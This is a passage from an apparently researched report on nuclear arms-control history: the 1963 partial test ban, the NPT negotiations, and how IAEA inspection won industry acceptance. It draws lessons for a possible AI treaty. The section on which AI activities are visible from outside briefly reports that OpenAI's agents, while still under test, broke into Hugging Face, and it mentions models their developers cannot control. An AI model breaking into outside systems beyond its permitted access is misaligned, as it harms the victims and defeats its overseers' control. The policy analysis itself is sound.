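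Both sides' fears went beyond seismology. Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies, and he later wrote that "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." He had some grounds for suspicion, because Eisenhower hoped inspections would open up Soviet society to qualified observers. In the United States, conservative Republican senators wanted a system nobody could evade, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep testing regardless of what inspectors could do. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, answered that the United States would run a greater risk without a test ban than with one.

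The sides also disagreed about who would run the monitoring posts, how large an area inspectors could search and who could serve on their teams. They narrowed some of these disputes. The United States and Britain accepted that each country would own and operate the posts on its territory. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed adding sealed automatic seismometers, or "black boxes", which American and Soviet scientists had suggested at a private conference. The United States thought seven black boxes in the Soviet Union might be enough, but the Soviet Union agreed to three.

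### The settlement of July 1963

In April 1959 Eisenhower had suggested a narrower ban that covered only the sea and the atmosphere up to 50 kilometers. Khrushchev rejected it because the United States could go on testing underground and in space. In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered a partial ban that also covered space, but the Soviet Union rejected that too because it still allowed underground tests.

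Khrushchev changed his mind the following summer. The Cuban missile crisis had made both governments more eager to reach some agreement, and in June 1963 Kennedy called for an end to Cold War hostility in a speech that Khrushchev praised. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time he didn't also ask for a halt to underground tests.

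Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain met Khrushchev in Moscow on 15 July. Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections, and Harriman saw no use in arguing. According to Harriman's telegram in the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, he and Hailsham said they would prefer a complete ban but would accept a partial one without inspection as a first step. The negotiators finished the text in ten days.

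Harriman thought Khrushchev mainly wanted to use the treaty against China, whose leaders were competing with him for influence over other communist parties. If most countries joined, China would look isolated. A partial ban would also restrict the United States less than before, because it was moving away from the very large warheads that most needed tests in the atmosphere. Concern about fallout had grown again after the tests of 1961 and 1962, and a partial ban would address that concern.

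The treaty has five articles. Each party promises not to carry out any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. This includes explosions for peaceful purposes, because outsiders could not tell them from weapons tests. The treaty also forbids an underground explosion if it causes radioactive debris "to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country that set it off. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

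The treaty does not mention verification. The parties assumed that each would rely on its national technical means, its own instruments for watching other countries from outside their territory. This approach suited the rule against radioactive debris crossing borders, because neighboring countries could sample the air themselves.

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, and he needed the Joint Chiefs' support to get those votes. They supported it on condition that the United States kept up a large program of underground tests, maintained its weapons laboratories, stayed ready to resume tests in the atmosphere and improved its detection of foreign tests. Edward Teller still told the senators that ratifying the treaty would give away the country's future safety. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October, according to the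 U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*.

### Cleaner air and more bombs

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain have not tested in the atmosphere since the treaty. By the end of 1963 more than 100 other countries had signed, but France and China refused. China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964, and both countries kept testing there for years. China carried out the last atmospheric test by any country in 1980.

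In the three decades after the treaty, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The treaty worked well as a public health measure, but Richards and Zavales conclude that it did not hold back the superpowers' weapons programs.

Those tests also gave seismologists the data they had lacked. After 1959 the US government increased its spending on seismology more than 30-fold, and its new program, Project Vela, set up about 125 standard stations around the world. By the early 1960s several researchers had noticed that when an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake sends much stronger waves along the surface. For example, an American explosion in the Aleutian Islands produced surface waves of magnitude 3.9, whereas an earthquake with equally strong interior waves would have produced surface waves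 of about 6.1. Comparing the two kinds of waves distinguishes explosions from earthquakes far more reliably than the first movement of the ground does.

By the late 1960s, seismologists needed no inspections to monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. Richards and Zavales believe the Geneva network would have done about ten times better. The technical case against a complete ban was therefore mostly mistaken, although nobody could have been sure of that at the time. Detection was also not the only obstacle, since a complete ban took another generation even after detection improved.

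### Later test bans

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Monitoring this limit required outsiders to estimate how large an explosion was, which is harder than detecting it. By the Kazakhstan formula, a permitted test of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.1. Anyone who took the formula from Nevada and applied it to that magnitude would conclude that the bomb had been about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American officials did accuse the Soviet Union of cheating, and the treaty was still stuck in the Senate in the 1980s, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*

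In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists used their own equipment on site to measure a Soviet test in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. Both sides checked their formulas by comparing these measurements with the seismic signals. The two governments negotiated new monitoring rules, which included visits to test sites, and the 1974 treaty took effect in 1990. By then, Soviet leaders had accepted the kind of access that Khrushchev had refused.

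The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. Its monitoring system has 170 seismic stations, the same number the Geneva experts had proposed, and other stations that detect sound in the air and sea or radioactivity in the air. Fifty of the seismic stations report continuously and can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Europe, Asia and North America. By the Kazakhstan formula, they would miss a muffled explosion only if it were smaller than about 2 kilotons. More than 90 percent of the system's 337 facilities are in place, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's explainer *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* (2026).

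The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified it, but nine of the 44 were not among them (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Members cannot use their right to on-site inspections until the treaty is in force.

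Even so, countries have largely stopped testing. They have carried out fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945, and none since North Korea's in 2017. But in October 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume testing to match what he said were secret tests by Russia and China. Both countries deny carrying out such tests, and Russia has said it would test if the United States did. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that runs the monitoring system, warned in Kommersant that a single test by a major power could set off a "domino effect".

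The argument about muffled explosions has also returned. In the autumn of 2026, American researchers blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to imitate a muffled nuclear test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). They want to get better at spotting the tests that China allegedly conducts in secret.

### Which AI activities are visible from outside

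One objection to an AI treaty, which Hatz attributes to Stewart, is that AI is digital and hard to detect. The test ban shows that rivals who can't detect everything can still reach an agreement if they limit it to what they can detect. For AI this would mean banning only activities that leave some trace outside a developer's buildings. The table lists the main candidates and the most likely ways to evade a ban on each.

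| Activity | What outsiders can observe | Where a ban would push it |
|---|---|---|
| Building very large data centers | Construction, power supply and cooling, partly from satellites | Smaller, scattered sites and methods that need less computing |
| Publishing model weights | Anyone can find and download them | Closed models, or private sharing of weights |
| Selling access to a model | Anyone can buy access and test it | Use inside companies and governments |
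| Breaking into outside computers | Victims may notice, without knowing who did it | Better containment, or better concealment |
| Training and testing inside a laboratory | Very little without the developer's cooperation | A ban limited to visible activities would not cover it |

The value of such a treaty depends on where the danger lies. Fallout came from the visible tests, so banning those dealt with most of it. A ban on releasing powerful models would similarly help against criminals who misuse models that anyone can obtain, but it would do little about a model that its own developer cannot control. OpenAI's agents were still undergoing a test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A ban on release would not restrict such tests, and it might lead developers to keep more of their strongest models in-house, where outside researchers could not study them.

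An AI treaty could also borrow from the rule about radioactive debris, which allows underground tests as long as the debris stays inside the testing country. The treaty could let each country develop and test models but hold it responsible if those models break into computers abroad. Governments would not need to inspect laboratories, since the victims would look for evidence on their own machines. But victims would find it harder to identify the culprit than in 1963, when only four countries had tested nuclear weapons, because many governments, companies and criminals could be behind a computer intrusion.

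AI development may also become harder to detect over time. A 5-kiloton bomb releases the same energy today as it did in 1963, so every improvement in seismometers made it easier to find. But AI developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less hardware. A treaty that banned only data centers above a certain size would become less effective unless governments kept lowering the limit. They might do better to count chips instead, but that would probably require inspectors.

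Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support for the 1963 treaty by promising a large program of underground tests, which committed the United States to the kind of testing that the negotiators had failed to ban. Governments and companies could strike the same bargain over AI, accepting limits on what they release in return for a promise that nobody will interfere with what they build for themselves.

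## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty was agreed

By the end of 1963 the superpowers had helped found the IAEA and stopped testing in the atmosphere, but neither step prevented other countries from building a bomb. The NPT of 1968 banned its non-nuclear members from building one and opened all their nuclear material to inspection, while five states kept their bombs.

### The Irish resolutions, 1958 to 1961

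The proposal came from Ireland, a small neutral country. In October 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the UN General Assembly to recognize the danger of more countries getting nuclear weapons. He withdrew the text when too few governments backed it, and tried again each year. In 1959 the Soviet Union abstained because Aiken's new text would have let the United States keep nuclear weapons on its allies' soil. In 1960 the United States abstained because the text asked states to show restraint before any treaty or inspection existed.

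On 4 December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted a third version. It called for a treaty under which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons or the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire control of such weapons. The first two articles of the NPT follow this outline closely. But the resolution was not binding, and the superpowers still disagreed about what "control" meant.

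The negotiations took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, which first met in March 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired it. Each had four allies on the committee, and the other eight members, including India, Mexico and Sweden, belonged to neither alliance. France refused to take its seat, and China was not a member.

### The shared NATO fleet

Serious talks on the spread of nuclear weapons began in 1965 and immediately stalled over West Germany. The United States had been sharing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies since the late 1950s, partly so that they would not build their own. American crews and allied forces handled some of these weapons together. Members of Congress who inspected US bases in Europe in 1960 found that American control over the weapons had become dangerously weak, as the historian Leopoldo Nuti recounts in Maddux (2017),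 *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews of research on nonproliferation.

Washington then proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of about 25 surface ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. The United States would keep a veto over firing the missiles. American officials hoped the fleet would satisfy West Germany's wish for a say in nuclear matters. Soviet officials saw it as a first step toward a German bomb, and because they remembered the German invasion of 1941, they cared about this issue most.

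The draft treaty that the United States presented in August 1965 left room for such a fleet. It banned transfers that would give another state or group of states independent power to use nuclear weapons, and a fleet under an American veto would not give them that power. The Soviet draft, presented a month later, banned any transfer of weapons or control over them, including through a group of states.

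By then the fleet had few supporters. France opposed it, Britain was unenthusiastic, and in December 1964 President Johnson had stopped pressing the allies to accept it. In the autumn of 1966 the US Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, negotiated treaty wording that ruled it out. NATO instead set up a Nuclear Planning Group, where West Germany and other allies could discuss nuclear strategy without owning any weapons.

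The Soviet Union made a concession too. American officials told their allies that the treaty would not forbid what it did not mention, such as stationing American bombs in Europe under American control. They showed this interpretation to Soviet officials, who did not contest it. The two governments reached agreement partly by leaving this issue out of the treaty, as they had with underground tests in 1963.

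### A draft with one article blank

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts to the Geneva committee, with Article III, on inspection, left blank. The Soviet Union wanted the IAEA to inspect every non-nuclear member. Five of those states, including West Germany and Italy, already had inspectors from Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy body, and did not want to give them up. Their industries also feared that outside inspectors would steal commercial secrets.

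New drafts in January 1968 filled the gap with a compromise. Under the treaty text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, states could conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". Euratom could therefore negotiate for its members and keep its own inspectors, as long as the IAEA could verify their findings. Talks on these agreements had to begin within 180 days of the treaty taking effect, so states joined before anyone had written the detailed rules.

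*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed AI treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also leaves those details for later. The NPT is a good precedent for postponing procedures, but its negotiators could rely on an agency that had been inspecting reactors for several years.

States without nuclear weapons won several changes to the draft treaty. The 1967 drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and at the urging of Mexico and others it became a binding article. Sweden added wording that talks on ending the arms race should succeed "at an early date". Mexico also obtained a firmer commitment to share civilian technology. Italy objected to a treaty of unlimited duration, and the final text set a first term of 25 years. India and others wanted the nuclear powers to commit to particular steps, such as ending production of fissile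 material for weapons, but did not get those commitments.

The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and 62 states signed that day. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks later, which delayed US Senate approval until March 1969. The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970.

### What each side gave and got

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualified were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The table gives the main articles in plain words.

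| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | They may not give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or help a non-nuclear state to get them |
| II | Non-nuclear states | They may not make or receive nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | Non-nuclear states and all exporters | Non-nuclear states accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material; exports to them must be under safeguards |
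| IV | All members | Everyone may use nuclear energy peacefully, and members able to help others should do so |
| V | All members | Non-nuclear states share in any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at the lowest possible charge |
| VI | All members | They must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
| X | All members | A member may leave on three months' notice, and after 25 years a majority decides how long to extend the treaty |

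Article III closed the loophole that let a country open one reactor to inspectors and build another without them, at least for members that declared all their material. Article V seemed valuable in the 1960s, when engineers hoped to dig canals with nuclear explosives, but it was never used.

Non-nuclear states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return they got access to reactors and some confidence that their neighbors would not acquire nuclear weapons either. The nuclear powers kept their arsenals and agreed not to spread the weapons, which they mostly did not want to do anyway. Their main concession was Article VI, which obliges them to negotiate on disarmament but sets no deadline.

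### Why two rivals wanted the same treaty

Scholars usually describe the NPT either as a grand bargain, in which states voluntarily gave up the bomb in return for other benefits, or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the two descriptions in a game-theoretic model. They argue that the superpowers had to coerce a few states, and could do so only because most others complied willingly.

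Suppose, for example, that 30 states could build a bomb. If all of them wanted one, stopping them would be too great a burden for the superpowers. But if 25 would rather do without as long as their neighbors also did, the superpowers would need to coerce only five. Stopping those five would also give the other 25 the reassurance they need to comply.

The superpowers had to act together because a state under pressure from one could turn to the other. If the United States threatened to abandon an ally over a weapons program and the Soviet Union offered to protect that ally, the United States would lose the ally and might still face a new nuclear power. Coe and Vaynman call this cooperation collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted against the interests of some states.

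Coe and Vaynman also ask why this did not happen in the 1950s. At the time, each superpower saw advantages in helping selected allies develop nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers changed their minds because France and China became much less obedient once they had the bomb.

In Maddux, Nuti rejects this explanation. He thinks the superpowers changed course because Soviet missiles could now reach the United States, which made any war that began in Europe far more dangerous for Americans. Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz summarizes them, give similar weight to mutual vulnerability. Nuti adds that Soviet leaders worried much more about Germany than about China. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said, "The treaty is directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany, and who thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear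 device in 1974, after West Germany had signed the treaty, the Soviet Union did not criticize the test.

Nuti's account fits the negotiations better, because the talks stalled over Germany and advanced once the plan for a NATO fleet was dropped. Coe and Vaynman better explain how two rivals could enforce a treaty against their own allies. On either account, each superpower had come to think that the spread of the bomb would hurt it more than arming its allies would help.

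### The promise of protection

A country that gives up nuclear weapons may still have an enemy that has them. In June 1968, through a UN Security Council resolution, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain pledged to seek immediate Council action to help any non-nuclear member of the treaty that was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. The guarantee was weak because each of the three could veto action against itself.

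Asterisk describes alliances as transactional, because states that wanted NATO or the Soviet Union to protect them had to give up their nuclear ambitions. After India's 1974 test, the United States renewed its guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. The historian Hal Brands, another reviewer in the Maddux collection, wonders how much of West Germany's and South Korea's restraint came from American promises and how much from the American troops stationed there.

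American protection was a large part of what some states got for signing the treaty, although the text does not mention this exchange. *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil, 2026) describes nonproliferation as a central part of American alliance policy over seven decades, in which the United States protected allies in return for an explicit commitment to renounce the bomb. If allies stop trusting that protection, they lose a reason to stay non-nuclear that IAEA inspections cannot replace.

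### An unequal treaty and the states outside it

The cutoff date of January 1967 permanently divided members into two classes. A country that tests a bomb today cannot join as a nuclear power, and only non-nuclear states have to accept safeguards. Amending the treaty requires approval from a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so any one of the five can block a change to their privileges.

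Article VI was supposed to make the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states temporary. BASIC, a research organization that works on nuclear disarmament, argues that the non-nuclear states renounced nuclear weapons in exchange for both peaceful nuclear technology and a binding promise on disarmament. The nuclear powers have cut their stockpiles considerably since the 1980s, but all of them still have nuclear weapons. Renunciation has therefore been much easier to enforce than disarmament.

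Some governments refused to join on these terms. India, which called the treaty discriminatory, stayed out, as did Israel and Pakistan. All three now have nuclear weapons. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined only in the 1990s. France said in 1968 that it would behave as though it had signed, while China denounced the treaty. Minval notes that neither became a member until 1992.

Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland find in *A subtle call to greatness* that holdouts could evade superpower pressure during the Cold War, when there were two superpowers, but found this harder once the United States stood alone. Members extended the treaty indefinitely in May 1995, after the Cold War had ended.

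The negotiators also made sure that holdouts could not keep the treaty from taking effect. It needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other signatories, so France, China and India could stay out without blocking it. Holdouts can still block the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

### Three versions for AI

The NPT shows that states will sometimes accept unequal limits on a powerful technology, and that rivals can agree on such limits. Several scholars have adapted its terms to AI.

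*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that regulate frontier AI and follow the safeguards of a new international agency. The domestic rules could require companies to report large training runs in advance, protect model weights and let outsiders test their models. Belfield estimates that the agreement would cover fewer than 1 percent of high-end chips.

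Chips have an advantage over uranium as a means of enforcement. They go out of date within a few years, so a country that loses access to new ones soon falls behind, whereas a stock of plutonium remains usable for decades. The chip supply chain is also more concentrated. Belfield notes that each type of equipment covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips each depend on a single company.

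Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would be stricter than the treaty he models it on. Article III lets a member export nuclear goods as long as the material involved comes under safeguards, even if the buyer has other plants that nobody inspects. Under Belfield's agreement, a country without adequate regulation could not buy large numbers of advanced chips. Nuclear exporters adopted a comparable rule only in 1992, when they began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material.

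O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, puts more weight on what members would receive. The countries that gain most from AI would have to share the benefits, for instance through cheap access to models, dedicated computing, help with local needs or cash. He wants poorer countries to lead in deciding what would make the agreement attractive to them. He also warns that a country might take shared chips or model weights and then leave. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* (If Anyone Builds It), from the same draft treaty, raises a similar concern about chip-making machines, which could keep supplying a country with chips for many years after it withdrew.

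Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, call their version "NPT+". It combines limits on who may have a technology with norms on how the leading states may use it. The NPT itself has no rule against using nuclear weapons, and the taboo on using them developed separately. According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear regime has done.

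| | What states give up | What they get | What the leading powers promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Nuclear weapons | Peaceful nuclear technology | To negotiate on disarmament |
| Belfield | Training frontier AI without approved regulation | Advanced chips and a share in research and benefits | To put their own developers under the same kind of rules |
| NPT+ | Acquiring the most dangerous AI | Probably civilian AI, if the regime follows the NPT | To observe norms on using it |
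| O'Keefe | Frontier AI that fails common safety standards | Access to models, computing, practical help or cash | To regulate their own developers and share the benefits |

Belfield and O'Keefe offer fairer terms than the NPT in one respect, because the leading countries would regulate their own companies from the start. It is doubtful that they would keep to this. Belfield built his plan partly on an American executive order on frontier AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. O'Keefe concedes that governments might be lenient with their leading companies, and that limits on a government's own AI projects would be harder to agree on.

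American chip policy has also moved away from fixed rules for every country. In its last days the Biden administration issued a regulation on chip exports to most of the world, partly to gain leverage in deals with individual countries. The Trump administration signaled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). It announced the repeal days later. By March 2026 Washington was tightening its review of advanced chip sales while promoting exports of complete packages of American AI technology, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The United States still attaches conditions to chip access, but it sets them itself and can change them without consulting the buyers.

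### Giving up AI or giving up the bomb

Most governments in 1968 could renounce nuclear weapons at little economic cost. They could still have nuclear reactors, and many had already concluded that a weapons program would be expensive and dangerous. Frontier AI might bring economic growth and scientific discoveries as well as military power, so a government could reasonably fear losing far more by not developing it. O'Keefe himself calls the wide range of beneficial uses for AI chips the most glaring difference from highly enriched uranium.

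States could give up dangerous ways of developing AI without giving up AI itself. Under Belfield's and O'Keefe's plans, they could use advanced models and, if they regulated them properly, build their own. Few could afford to compete at the frontier anyway. Belfield expects a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars before long. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) recommends helping other countries get useful AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing.

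This reply is fairly persuasive for countries that have no realistic prospect of building a frontier model. They would still depend on suppliers, and more heavily than reactor buyers do. A reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, but a company can cut off access to its AI model instantly. Members would probably want guarantees of continued service, and perhaps help defending themselves against countries with stronger AI. O'Keefe's three commitments do not include an equivalent of nuclear protection.

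Richer countries with ambitions of their own would be harder to satisfy. Belfield expects objections from large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which lacked effective regulation of frontier AI when he wrote. These importers are more like West Germany in the 1960s than the many states that had no prospect of building a bomb. West Germany got an alliance, a voice in NATO planning and special terms for Euratom.

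China is the greatest difficulty. Belfield thinks the new agency would more likely consist of American allies and exclude China, and his chip agreement would grow out of export controls aimed mainly at China. O'Keefe leaves the question of Chinese membership open. The NPT could begin without China in 1970 because China was then a minor nuclear power and both superpowers supported the treaty. In AI, China is the main rival, so its position is closer to the Soviet Union's. Without its cooperation, countries that the United States refused to supply could turn to China, much as a state under pressure from one superpower could once turn to the other.

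China would need to offer chips as well as models to replace American supplies fully. O'Keefe notes that China is trying to build an independent chip industry and already offers technology to poorer countries with fewer conditions. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), like the AI Frontiers essay, rejects the idea that American chips are a permanent chokepoint. A treaty that relied on withholding chips would therefore work best while China lacked good substitutes, which is also when the treaty would look most like a new Baruch Plan to Beijing.

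## How a commercial nuclear industry came to accept inspection

Companies in several countries were building and selling reactors for profit when governments negotiated the NPT. West Germany, Italy and Japan resisted its inspections largely on behalf of their industries. They ratified the treaty only after negotiators had limited where inspectors could go and what they could learn. This is the closest nuclear parallel to the situation in AI, where some argue that private firms make the technology ungovernable.

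### Private reactors and public support

The McMahon Act of 1946 made the US government the only legal owner of fissile material and of the plants that produced it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and own reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission, which leased them the fuel. Manufacturers still held back from building large plants until the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped their liability for accidents. In 1964 Congress allowed companies to own their fuel and scheduled government leasing to end in 1973.

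General Electric and Westinghouse dominated the new business. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of about $66 million, and the utility buying it expected cheaper electricity than from coal. Both companies priced such contracts low to create a market, and lost heavily on them. American utilities went on to order about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967. The two companies also sold reactors in Italy, West Germany, Japan, Spain, Switzerland and India. Foreign firms soon competed with them, and in 1968 Siemens, which had learned from Westinghouse under license, won the contract for Argentina's first power reactor.

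Governments were still involved in almost every part of the industry. Westinghouse's design came from the Navy's submarine reactors, and General Electric's came from experiments at Argonne. The US government owned every American enrichment plant, so anyone who bought an American reactor normally depended on Washington for fuel. Washington also helped pay for exports. India, for example, bought General Electric's Tarapur power station with a cheap American loan. In Britain and France, state agencies developed the reactors and state utilities bought most of them. Weapons work stayed under government control even where companies did it. General Electric ran the Hanford plutonium plant for almost two decades, but the government owned the plant and its plutonium and covered the costs.

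The IAEA's founding provides little evidence about commercial resistance to inspection, because almost no commercial nuclear industry existed in 1956. The NPT is better evidence because its negotiators argued about inspection in 1967, during the first great rush of reactor orders, when exporters were already competing for customers abroad.

### What companies feared from inspectors

A formerly confidential history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), which led the American side in the negotiations, records the objections. Early in 1967 the United States proposed that non-nuclear members accept IAEA safeguards "as soon as practicable". West Germany and other members of Euratom, which already had its own inspectors, objected that IAEA inspectors might steal industrial secrets. France, which did not intend to sign the treaty, had raised the same fear in 1966 about inspectors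 from Eastern Europe.

The Euratom governments also complained that France would gain an advantage. French companies, exempt from IAEA inspection, could keep their plants closed to outsiders while their German and Italian competitors opened theirs. American and British companies would gain the same advantage. Inspection could also cost a manufacturer money if it had to stop a production line while someone measured what was in it.

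Japan had no regional inspectorate to shield it from IAEA inspection. In September 1967 its officials said that the agency's existing methods were too intrusive and would endanger the growth of Japan's nuclear industry. An American team went to Japan that November to reassure them that the treaty would not ban research on enrichment, and that its ban on explosive devices would not cover breeder reactors, which make more fissile material than they use.

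These were real commercial worries, but they were also useful to people who disliked the treaty for other reasons. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought some members of the West German government wanted to use the inspection issue to defeat the treaty. The agency also believed the allies' main difficulties were with the articles that kept them from having nuclear weapons, rather than with Article III, on inspection. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the delay came from industry.

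The resistance almost removed compulsory inspection from the treaty. In December 1967 Philip Farley, a senior State Department official, argued that inspection was desirable but not worth damaging relations with West Germany and Italy. Henry Owen, the department's head of policy planning, wanted the treaty only to encourage inspection unless the Soviet Union accepted the American wording by 15 January 1968. The agency answered that Congress strongly supported inspection and that non-nuclear countries such as Egypt and Israel needed it to trust each other. On 15 January the Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, offered to accept the American text.

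### The offers of December 1967

American negotiators had first tried to calm the allies by pointing out that a country could refuse any individual inspector. They also asked Britain to join the United States in opening civilian plants voluntarily. On 2 December 1967 President Johnson announced that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities, public and private, except "those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer, but the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors to its territory.

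Johnson's offer answered the complaint about unequal treatment more directly than any promise of secrecy could, because General Electric and Westinghouse would face the same inspectors as Siemens. But the offer did not produce immediate agreement. Within days, Japan and all the NATO members outside Euratom were ready to accept any of three versions of the inspection article, but West Germany would accept only one, with political assurances, and Italy supported none.

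In practice the offer changed little for American companies. All five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed voluntary agreements with the IAEA, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). The American and British agreements allow roughly the access that Johnson had promised, while the Chinese, French and Soviet ones allow less. None gives inspectors nearly the rights they have in states without nuclear weapons. The IAEA also had little reason to use scarce staff in the nuclear-weapon states, since a government that openly owns bombs does not need to divert civilian plutonium secretly. The offers mattered mainly as a concession to competitors, and they let foreign governments tell their companies that Americans would bear the same burden.

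### Euratom keeps its inspectors

Euratom had unusual powers. Its founding treaty made it the formal owner of the fissile material in its members' civilian plants and allowed its inspectors to enter those plants. The Soviet Union objected that Euratom inspections amounted to allies inspecting each other.

In March 1967 the United States proposed that the IAEA check Euratom's safeguards rather than replace them. If the two bodies failed to agree within three years, the IAEA would apply its own safeguards. The Euratom countries rejected this deadline, and in April Roshchin rejected even a softer version. At the end of August, according to records released by the U.S. State Department, American officials still held that the treaty had to let Euratom's safeguards continue. A few days later Roshchin produced the wording that let states negotiate jointly with the IAEA.

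Euratom's experts then set out their own conditions. They wanted inspectors to follow nuclear material rather than examine whole facilities. They also wanted the IAEA to verify Euratom's findings, and other countries to keep supplying nuclear fuel until the two bodies had agreed on how this verification would work. Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, complained that the IAEA might end up checking papers. In January 1968 the United States answered publicly that the IAEA should use existing records and avoid duplication, provided it could satisfy itself that nobody had diverted material.

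Companies that objected to inspectors still risked eventually running out of fuel if there was no safeguards agreement. European reactors of American design needed American enriched uranium, which Article III let suppliers export only under safeguards. Belgium asked Washington and London whether supplies would continue if the talks with the IAEA failed, and Britain promised to keep supplying any state that was still negotiating in good faith.

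In April 1973, Euratom and its seven non-nuclear members signed their agreement with the IAEA. The European Commission (1979) lists the seven as Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. When they signed, the IAEA had already written a model agreement for every other member of the treaty.

### Writing the model agreement

The IAEA's earlier rules were written for single plants and shipments and did not fit the NPT, so in April 1970 the agency's board set up a committee to design a standard agreement. About 40 to 50 states took part at any one time. Ungerer (1971), one of five negotiators' accounts collected in *Safeguards*, describes the bargaining from the West German side. Many states with large nuclear industries had signed the treaty but said they would ratify it only if they got satisfactory terms, so they could hold out for a system their companies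 would tolerate.

After 82 sessions the committee produced a text that the IAEA published as INFCIRC/153, short for Information Circular 153. It has several protections for industry:

- Inspectors on routine visits normally go only to "strategic points", agreed places where they can measure or watch nuclear material most easily, and not through the whole plant.
- The IAEA may ask only for the information it needs for safeguards, and it must keep commercial secrets.
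- It must avoid undue interference with a plant's operation, its economics and its safety.
- A state can refuse a proposed inspector.
- The state runs its own accounting system and the IAEA verifies the results, which spares companies from dealing with two full sets of auditors.

The last of these also met Japan's demand for equal treatment. Countries outside Euratom did not want heavier inspection than countries inside it, and a country with a good national system could now get similar relief. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, another contributor to the collection, wanted inspectors to treat each part of a plant as a closed block, so that they could measure the material going in and out without learning about the process inside. He thought safeguards should not be "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder".

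The committee also set yearly ceilings on routine inspection, counted in inspector-days, each of which allows one inspector up to eight hours at a plant. The ceiling depends on the kind of plant and on the amount of nuclear material it holds or the amount it handles in a year, whichever is greater. This amount is measured in "effective kilograms", which count plutonium at its full weight and multiply the weight of enriched uranium by the square of its enrichment.

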